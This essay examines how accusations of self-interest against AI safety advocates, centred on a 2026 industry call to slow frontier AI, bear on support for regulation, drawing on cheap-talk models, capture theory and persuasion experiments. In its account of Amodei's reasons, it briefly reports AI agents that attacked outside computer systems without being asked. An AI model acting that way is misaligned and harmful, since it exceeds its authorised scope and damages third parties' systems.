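# How suspicion of advocates' motives affects public acceptance of AI safety measures

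## Who is suspected, and of what

Critics often accuse people who call for rules on artificial intelligence of seeking profit, publicity or protection from competitors rather than safety. A motive attribution is a listener's judgement of why someone says or proposes something, and listeners make such judgements about every kind of safety advocate, including companies, researchers, campaign groups and officials. These judgements can affect the success of safety measures, which are rules and practices that aim to reduce harm from AI, such as outside testing, disclosure, licensing or a slowdown. A sound measure may fail because people distrust whoever proposed it, though a measure may deserve to fail if its proposers shaped it for their own benefit.

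This argument became central to American politics in September 2026, when leaders of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, called for a coordinated slowdown while some of these companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke asked what they had to gain.

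### The slowdown call of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation on X (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

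Coxon expected people to question his motives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the post, which had more than 115 million views a day later. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

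Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own warning on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or check safety claims) lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Amodei named the research group METR as a possible evaluator, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
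2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He also mentioned that Anthropic's earlier advocacy had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

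The endorsements came within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at half past twelve. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening, though he thought the details needed work. Other executives refused or hedged. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to ensure the safety of its own models, and that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of resident evaluators but objected to control by "a handful of entities".

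Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic might file for a public share sale that same week, and that observers expected it to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Its leaders therefore had a conflict of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from the outcome of something they advise on or judge, whatever they feel or intend. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but still criticized him over the share sale, writing that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman announced such a delay in an interview released the same day as Karpf's essay, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

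Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied to the companies late on Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an "election-season psyop". He also told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products do (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Altman largely agreed with him on one point, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting (ABC News, *AI rivals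 found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

President Trump went further than Sacks. On Monday 14 September, he called AI risk a hoax in a series of posts and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). ABC News quoted him describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

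### What the critics suspect

People have suggested several things that safety advocates might gain, and each suspicion could be true or false independently of the others. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguished three before rejecting them all: the companies are advertising, they are changing the subject, or they want rules that shut out competitors. Advertising and changing the subject could benefit the companies even if no law passed. Shutting out competitors through rules would require a law, or at least an agreement among companies, so people can check that suspicion against the text of a proposal.

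**Danger as advertising.** As Alexander paraphrases this charge, an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a customer's office work. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast on communications, made a version of it in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. He described the executives' bleak predictions as "part fundraising", and partly about justifying their existence, engaging an audience and ego. The predictions could help raise money, according to the article, because if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, then perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and investors should back those few. The charge makes most sense as a claim about investors and large business customers, since fear may put consumers off. Sacks himself complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy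 Teneo, offered Axios the plainer explanation that some executives mean what they say.

**Extinction as distraction.** Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven future threats than the environmental cost of data centres, uncontrolled hacking incidents, mass surveillance or AI in warfare. She said military AI systems already help to kill people. Hacking is a weak example, because Amodei bases his essay partly on a hacking incident at a competitor and admits to similar, milder ones at Anthropic. The rest of her criticism could hold even if the warning about extinction is true, because attention is limited and a true warning about one danger can crowd out another. Unlike Sacks, who wants fewer rules, Shoker wants more scrutiny of AI companies.

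**Rules that keep out competitors.** This is the charge of regulatory capture: regulation that somebody makes or applies to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. A standard example, which the commentator Erick Erickson used in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old American airline regulator, which in forty years never admitted a new major carrier. Applied to AI, the word covers several different routes to an advantage:

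- *Fixed costs.* An audit costs a large company little in proportion to its revenue and may be more than a start-up can pay. Erickson makes this argument, and adds that Amodei's essay leaves out product liability, whose cost would grow with a company's reach.
- *Frozen positions.* If everyone slows down together, whoever leads at that moment keeps the lead. Olson attributes this point to Sacks and to the venture capitalist Bill Gurley.
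- *Permission to coordinate.* Rivals that agree on how fast to develop their products would ordinarily risk breaking antitrust law. Sacks's word "cartel" refers to this.
- *Limits on open-weight models.* These are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and they compete with the paid services of the frontier developers. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt in July, charged that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban on such models while seeking to ban everything that made them good. Anthropic was by then the only leading developer that had not signed an open letter in their defence, which Nvidia had organised. OpenAI and Google had signed late.

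Karpf's suspicion is about who writes the rules. He thought the three steps were potentially good ideas in the abstract, but that in their details they all benefited Anthropic. One proposal, for example, would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already used. He wanted the government to enforce the law against the whole industry, as it does when it places supervisors inside banks.

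**Evaluators and non-profits under influence.** Amodei's plan depends on outsiders whom people trust, so critics criticised them too. Sacks wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Olson reported the same objection from industry sceptics and wrote that safety research organisations commonly employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the models for their analyses, and take money from funders concerned with human extinction.

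This charge combines two worries, one about donors and one about careers. Erickson pointed out that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic's owners also finance the movement that wants Anthropic regulated. His column documents payments but offers no case in which a donor changed what a group or an evaluator said. It is also weak as independent testimony, because Erickson disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of it at his request. The worry about careers, which Karpf put best, doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or take instructions from a donor. He argued that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic and has an engineer's skills but a fifth of an engineer's salary will eventually apply for a job there.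 If the evaluator's salary matches the company's, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in the company. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Several of the people who make these charges also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that would have to slow down, Meta has released open models, and Sacks invests in technology companies. These interests don't show that the charges are wrong, just as a share sale doesn't show that Amodei is wrong.

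### The capture charge from 2023 to 2025

The charge was more than three years old by the time of Amodei's essay. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Critics answered that a company already ahead of its rivals was asking for a licensing requirement that it could meet and its rivals perhaps could not. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

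By 2025 the main target of suspicion was Anthropic, and the proposals in dispute were state laws. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports a 14 October post in which Sacks, then still in the White House, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his own fear of the technology. "This technology really is more akin to something grown than something made," Clark wrote, and he said its makers did not fully understand it. Clark replied to Sacks that Anthropic had revised its views on regulation through its work with start-ups, that it saw the importance of a single federal standard, and that he would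 like to work with Sacks on one.

Sacks and Clark were partly arguing about different things. Sacks had made a claim about a strategy and its effect on small companies, while Clark's essay was evidence of what Clark believed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the quarrel was a real disagreement about the nature of AI. If that is correct, their fear is not an act, but the rules Anthropic favours might still benefit the company, because a sincere person can propose a self-serving rule without noticing. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites, agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought this made the company's position worse, since it kept building what its staff feared.

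### Speaker, warning and rule

A listener who hears Amodei call for a slowdown can form separate opinions about whether to trust him, whether AI is as dangerous as he says, and whether governments should adopt what he proposes. Critics often don't separate them. Sacks, for instance, doubted the companies' motives, told an interviewer that the alarm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and opposed an approval regime. His three opinions were consistent with one another, but that doesn't show that his distrust produced the other two.

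People's view of an advocate's motives does not always determine whether they support regulation. The technology investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, was sure that Amodei was sincere but resisted the plan because he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". The journalist Timothy Noah supported regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but he also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

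Belief in the warning also does not always go with support for safety measures. A person may accept that advanced AI is dangerous but reject a slowdown because China might not join it. Another may think talk of extinction absurd but want compulsory testing because of fraud or cyberattacks. Distrust of a company can even be a reason to regulate it, since people who trust a company see less need for inspections. A survey that finds low trust in AI executives therefore does not by itself show how many people would vote against the rules those executives propose.

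## How much an advocate's interest should count

A listener who accepts that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a share sale when they called for a slowdown still has to decide how to treat their advice. She might discount it, ignore it, or count it as a reason to oppose the rules they propose. Economists and political scientists have studied advice from people with a stake in the outcome for more than forty years. Their models suggest that the right response depends on which rules the adviser would gain from and on whether anyone can check his claims.

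### Advice that costs nothing to give

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, true or false, and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) set out the standard model. In the model, an adviser knows something the listener doesn't. He sends her a message, she acts on it, and her action affects them both. Each knows what the other wants.

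Suppose the right strictness for an AI rule lies somewhere between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a complete halt), and the listener considers every value equally likely. The adviser knows the right value. The listener wants the rule to match it, while the adviser wants a rule that is stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strictness hurts his competitors. Each person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one they want.

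An adviser cannot give exact, honest reports that the listener will believe. If she believed every number, an adviser who knew that the right value was 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would foresee this and subtract 0.1, which would give him a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that he can, in effect, credibly report only which of several ranges contains the truth. In *Cheap Talk*, an MIT economics lecture, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in this case each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias. With a bias of 0.1, only two ranges fit, "mild" (0 to 0.3) and "serious" (0.3 to 1). The listener responds with the midpoint of the reported range, so she chooses a rule of 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the truth is below 0.3, he prefers to say "mild", and if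 it is above 0.3, he prefers to say "serious", so he has no reason to lie.

The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn. With a bias of 0.02, the adviser's messages can distinguish up to five ranges, but with a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one range, so the adviser conveys nothing. Laboratory tests by Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, supported this relationship, though their subjects revealed more than the model predicts.

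The listener also learns more when an adviser who favours strict rules calls the danger "mild" than when he calls it "serious", because "mild" leaves a range of possibilities less than half as wide. But she can correct for his bias only if she knows its direction and size, and people dispute both for AI companies. Sacks thinks the companies want more regulation than the danger warrants, while Shoker thinks they would rather avoid scrutiny of what they already do.

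Cheap talk conveys no information if the adviser wants the same answer whatever the truth is. Wolitzky gives the case of a sender who always wants the listener to say yes. A rational listener ignores him and acts on what she already believed. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. A company that would endorse any licensing law, good or bad, is in the sender's position.

Even such an adviser may be able to give useful advice about which option is better. Wolitzky takes an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller earns the same from either of two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe that both are excellent, but she can believe the seller about which is better, because he gains nothing by lying about that. His advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An advocate who badly wanted some AI law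 but didn't care which could likewise give honest advice about which of two drafts is better. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since a seller who earned slightly more from one good would probably recommend that one. AI companies are rarely indifferent between two drafts of a law.

### What can make an interested speaker believable

In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied voters who know little and must rely on others. In their model, which Lupia (2004) outlines in a set of slides, a voter chooses between two options. A speaker, who may be lying, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure what he knows and what he wants. If nothing else constrains him, he can persuade her only if she thinks he knows the subject and his interests match hers.

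This is close to source credibility, which is how expert and honest an audience thinks a speaker is, but it replaces honesty with shared interests. The interests need to match only on the choice at hand. Airline passengers trust a pilot to land safely because he is on the plane too, whatever they think of the airline's prices. Similarly, an AI executive shares the public's interest in surviving but may not share its view of who should pay for precautions. Trust also depends on how listeners perceive a speaker's interests, so a listener may reject an honest expert whose interests she has misjudged.

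The main addition in Lupia and McCubbins's model was three outside forces that can substitute for the speaker's own qualities. Jurors, for example, believe witnesses they have never met, partly because lawyers cross-examine them and the state prosecutes perjury.

A speaker gains less from a false claim if the listener, or someone she trusts, is likely to check it.

A penalty deters a lie if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the liar's gain. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a false safety claim and has a 20% chance of being found out. A $30 million fine would cost it $6 million on average, so lying would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the lie. Smaller penalties can still limit how much a speaker exaggerates. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) studied cases where lying is possible but costly,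 and found that speakers still exaggerate and that the cost of lying determines how much they reveal.

A speaker who visibly spends money or gives something up shows that the outcome matters to him at least that much, but not why it matters. A company that spends $10 million lobbying for a law may be frightened of AI, or may expect the law to earn it $50 million. Such an act shows sincerity, and so counts as a costly signal, only if someone seeking profit would refuse to do the same. Coxon's departure from Anthropic before his shares vested comes closer to this than a lobbying budget does.

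Verification and penalties work better for reports of past events than for forecasts. An investigator with access can establish whether OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Nobody can yet check whether a future model will escape human control, and a court could hardly punish someone for a sincere prediction that turned out wrong. The most alarming warnings are forecasts, so listeners have to rely more on their judgement of the speaker.

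### What an endorsement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that judgement should matter. Suppose a listener knows nothing about a proposed AI rule and gives it a 50% chance of being good, meaning it would do the public more good than harm. She then learns that an advocate has endorsed it. She should estimate how often this advocate would endorse a good rule and how often a bad one. Because she started from 50%, the new probability that the rule is good is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

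The table applies this to four advocates, with invented figures. The last column gives the probability if the advocate declines to endorse the rule.

| Advocate | Endorses good rules | Endorses bad rules | Chance the rule is good, if endorsed | Chance the rule is good, if not endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Gains from most rules | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
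| Gains mainly from bad rules | 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |
| Loses by the rule | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The disinterested advocate's endorsement raises the listener's confidence that the rule is good from 50% to 80%. An advocate who gains from most rules endorses nearly everything, so his endorsement raises it only to 56%. If he endorsed every rule, it would stay at 50%, as in the babbling case. An ordinary conflict of interest therefore makes an endorsement very weak evidence for the rule, but not evidence against it. An endorsement lowers the listener's confidence only if the advocate is more likely to endorse bad rules than good ones, as in the third row. Someone who says "Anthropic wants this, so it must be bad" is assuming this about Anthropic, and a share sale alone doesn't justify that assumption.

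A listener usually can't tell which kind of advocate she is hearing. Suppose she thinks he either has no stake or gains mainly from bad rules. With these figures, his endorsement would count against the rule only if she were more than two thirds sure that he gains mainly from bad rules. If she thinks he gains either from most rules or mainly from bad ones, the threshold falls to 40%. Strong suspicion can therefore justify turning against a proposal, but the listener needs grounds to suspect specifically that the advocate profits from what makes the rule bad.

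The endorsement in the last row is the most informative in the table, because an advocate who expects to lose from a rule seldom supports it unless it is good. His opposition lowers the probability that the rule is good only from 50% to 42%, since he would oppose most good rules too. The same reasoning applies to other critics with a stake in the outcome, so the opposition of Nvidia's Huang to new laws should change a listener's view only slightly. But the listener should take it seriously when a company that usually gains from regulation declines to support a rule.

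Several endorsements can raise the probability more than one does if they are independent. Two disinterested advocates who judged the rule separately would raise it to 94%. If Amodei and the three executives who endorsed his plan each belonged in the second row and had judged separately, the four would raise it to 73%. If all four supported the plan because of the same interest, the last three endorsements would add almost nothing to the first.

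An advocate's interest may also count differently from one statement to the next. Amodei's admission of hacking incidents at Anthropic could embarrass the company, so a listener has good reason to believe it. His proposal that competitors accept tests Anthropic already uses deserves more caution. A listener who trusts both statements equally will probably trust the admission too little or the proposal too much.

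### How a company can profit from its own regulation

Some people suspect companies of wanting regulation, even though it costs them money. The usual explanation goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions that governments impose on an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. People now associate the article with regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

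Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want rules when it could ask for cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. By his figures, a $2.5 billion subsidy would have been worth as much to the industry. But a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a quota can keep them out. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The airline regulator that Erickson invoked against Amodei was another of Stigler's examples.

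He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry twice the load of trucks that served two or more, which competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were tighter where railway journeys were shorter and trucks could compete best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Limits for four-wheeled trucks were also looser where the roads were better. That pattern fits a genuine concern about damage to roads, which suggests that a rival's interest and the public's could shape the same rule.

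Later scholars have found Stigler's thesis too sweeping. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists his famous sentence first among his article's weaknesses, calling it an overclaim. Stigler's own evidence complicates the argument that regulation favours the biggest companies. Small firms have votes and sympathy, so politicians often give them extra benefits. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

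The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a more moderate version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Rules that improve health or safety overall can still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. Such rules may still be worth having. Proving that an AI law would favour Anthropic would therefore not settle whether the law was good, and would not by itself move the company into the third row of the table.

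Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described how a company can gain from a burden that it also bears. They considered one dominant firm with many small rivals. If a rule raises the rivals' production costs, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In an extreme case, a mandatory product standard might shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that proposed it.

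The gain depends on the market. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by:

> rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

Suppose a dominant firm has half the market, and a 1% rise in price leads customers to cut their purchases by 0.5% and rivals to increase their output by 1%. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers would instead cut their purchases by 2%, the price rises by only $2, so raising rivals' costs is most profitable when customers have no alternative to the product.

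Much of the argument about AI concerns fixed costs, such as the cost of an annual audit, which don't depend on how much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that earlier research mostly dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost harms competition mainly by driving small firms out of the market or discouraging them from starting.

Suppose an AI law requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on audits and reports. A large company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. If both had kept a fifth of their revenue as profit before the law, the large company would still earn $3.995 billion, while the start-up would go from a $2 million profit to a $3 million loss.

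The details of the law can reverse this. If it exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, and a company just above the line would pay 1% of its revenue. If the law instead charged every developer 0.1% of revenue to pay for public inspectors, the large company would owe $20 million and the start-up $10,000.

The large company must also recover its $5 million, so supporting the original law makes commercial sense only if the start-ups that closed would have taken at least that much of its profit. A fixed cost does not hold back a competitor of the same size. The fixed-cost version of the capture charge is therefore more plausible when a company fears small newcomers than when its main rivals are other frontier developers, which can all afford the audit.

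### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains why an industry might want a rule but not how the industry gets the public to agree. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

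In this account, the Baptists supply a public reason that the bootleggers could not themselves offer. The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet, and the theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. Yandle wanted to explain why inefficient rules last. He later called his idea "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in his a16z essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that bootleggers usually win, and that they use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. His evidence was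 that the biggest banks grew bigger after the Dodd-Frank Act. That growth fits his theory but doesn't show that the banks shaped the law for that purpose, since compliance costs could have had the same effect without anyone intending it.

Andreessen also used "bootlegger" more broadly than Yandle did. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers gained from the law itself. Researchers' salaries may depend on public concern about AI, but researchers don't sell products that compete with the ones a law would restrict. Their interest is a reason to discount their warnings, though it gives them no obvious reason to prefer a law that protects Anthropic from start-ups to one that doesn't.

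If a salary were enough to make someone a bootlegger, the term would cover nearly everyone in the debate, including Andreessen. He co-founded a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, as Shin (2023) noted in *Fortune*, and such firms invest in start-ups, which he expected AI regulation to hurt. The theory can identify people who might gain from a rule, but a critic must point to specific provisions to show that a particular law serves those people at the public's expense.

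### Whether motives bear on a rule's merits

Some people respond to all such suspicions by saying that motives are irrelevant. Identically worded audit requirements will prevent the same accidents and close the same start-ups whether a frightened researcher or a greedy executive proposes them. Even Andreessen conceded that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that people should judge the arguments on their merits, although he then questioned motives himself.

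The reply is right about what makes a rule good, and about how a listener should reason when she can judge the text for herself. If she can see that a bill exempts small companies, she doesn't need to guess whether its sponsor wanted to crush them. Suppose careful reading has made her 95% confident that a rule is good, and she then learns that its proposer gains mainly from bad rules. By the table's figures, her confidence should fall only to about 92%. Knowing the proposer's interests still helps her decide which clauses to read twice.

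Few people can evaluate an AI safety measure for themselves. Most voters will never read an AI bill, and a legislator who reads every line may not know whether a given test would detect a dangerous model. If she accepts the test because Anthropic's engineers recommend it, she is relying on them, and their motives bear on how much she should believe.

Some choices also fall outside the text. A law may leave officials to decide later which evaluators qualify and which tests are enough, so its effect depends on who influences those decisions. Karpf's worry that Anthropic would write the rules for its competitors is partly about this. The proposer also chooses which rules to put forward, so every clause in a proposal may be reasonable while the most useful one is missing. Erickson, for example, complained that Amodei's essay left out product liability. Readers will miss such a gap if they judge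 only the text, but they might look for it if they ask what the proposer would prefer to avoid.

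## Experiments on suspected motives outside AI

By the reasoning above, a careful listener treats advice from a speaker with a stake in the outcome as weak evidence and seldom counts it against a proposal. Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether ordinary listeners do this. They typically give randomly chosen groups the same message but change one detail about the speaker, such as his past employer or the reason he gives for his view. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between their answers comes from that detail.

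Researchers often express the difference as an effect size, d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Most of the studies below measured trust in the speaker, while fewer measured support for a policy or project, or belief in a claim.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

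In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. Some readers believed it came from a prosecutor, and others believed it came from a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have served his interests. When he argued for stronger law enforcement, he was very persuasive (Rozenberg Quarterly, *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*), and at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. The experiment measured policy support, since readers gave their opinion on how the justice system should work.

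Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked for the reasoning behind such results in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, described the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the river. The researchers varied what participants knew about him in two ways:

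- *His background.* He had previously worked either with environmental interests or with industry. A past with environmentalists might have given him a one-sided picture of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias.
- *His audience.* He spoke either to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. In front of environmentalists he might say what they wanted to hear, whatever he thought himself. The researchers called this a reporting bias.

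Participants thought the former ally of environmentalists was sincere when he defended the river, but they found him less persuasive than a man with an industrial past who said the same thing, because they suspected that the former ally's view of the facts was skewed. When the speaker told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought him insincere and were also less persuaded.

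Wood explained both results by how listeners account for a speaker's statement. If the speaker's past or audience already explains what he says, listeners give less credit to the facts. If his past or audience should have pushed him the other way, listeners conclude that the facts must be strong. The experiment measured trust in the speaker and opinions on the town's choice.

Both suspicions appear in the dispute about AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of a reporting bias when he called its warnings a strategy. Andreessen's "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, would have a knowledge bias. Albergotti's judgment that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" addressed only the charge of insincerity. If listeners treat AI executives as participants treated the lawyer, many will accept that Amodei means what he says but still discount it, reasoning that someone who has spent years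 among people worried about AI would naturally be worried.

Wood listed nine earlier studies, including Walster's, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people. These studies mostly compared a surprising speaker with a predictable one, so they don't show whether surprise helps or self-interest hurts. In 1968, Koeske and Crano added a third group, who heard from a speaker they knew nothing about. The predictable speaker seemed slightly less credible than this unknown one but was equally persuasive. On that evidence, speakers lose little by arguing for their own side, and most of the difference comes from what they gain by arguing against it.

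Wood also expected the bonus for surprising speakers to have a limit. Listeners who find a position unacceptable may refuse to believe that the facts led anyone to it, even a speaker they would not expect to hold it. By this argument, a former sceptic who called for a halt to AI development would impress undecided people more than people who thought the idea absurd.

### Companies that admit to a commercial motive

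Companies often back measures that would benefit both the public and themselves, and have to choose which benefit to talk about. The psychologist Bart Terwel studied this choice at Leiden University in experiments on carbon capture and storage, a technology that collects carbon dioxide at power plants and buries it underground. The Dutch research programme that funded the work had a stake in the results because its partners included oil and gas companies, electricity companies and environmental groups that favoured the technology.

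Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, began with an online survey of 264 Dutch people. Each answered questions about a real organisation, either an environmental group or an industrial company. Respondents trusted the environmental groups more, by 5.02 to 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. They considered both kinds of organisation equally competent, but thought the environmental groups acted for the public and the companies for themselves. When Terwel controlled for these perceived motives, the gap in trust disappeared. However, the survey can't establish whether the distrust or the suspicion of motives came first, because people who already distrust a company may assume the worst about its motives.

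He then tested what a company could say to gain more trust. In the first experiment, 78 students read part of a report in favour of carbon capture. Half believed that environmental groups had written it, and half that industrial companies had. The extract gave either an environmental argument, that the new power plants would cause less acidification, or an economic one, that Dutch exports would grow. Students trusted the authors more when the argument matched the motive they expected (4.12 versus 3.55). The difference, an effect size of about 0.45, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

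The second experiment, with 51 students, dealt only with industrial companies and gave a clearer result:

| Arguments in the companies' report | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

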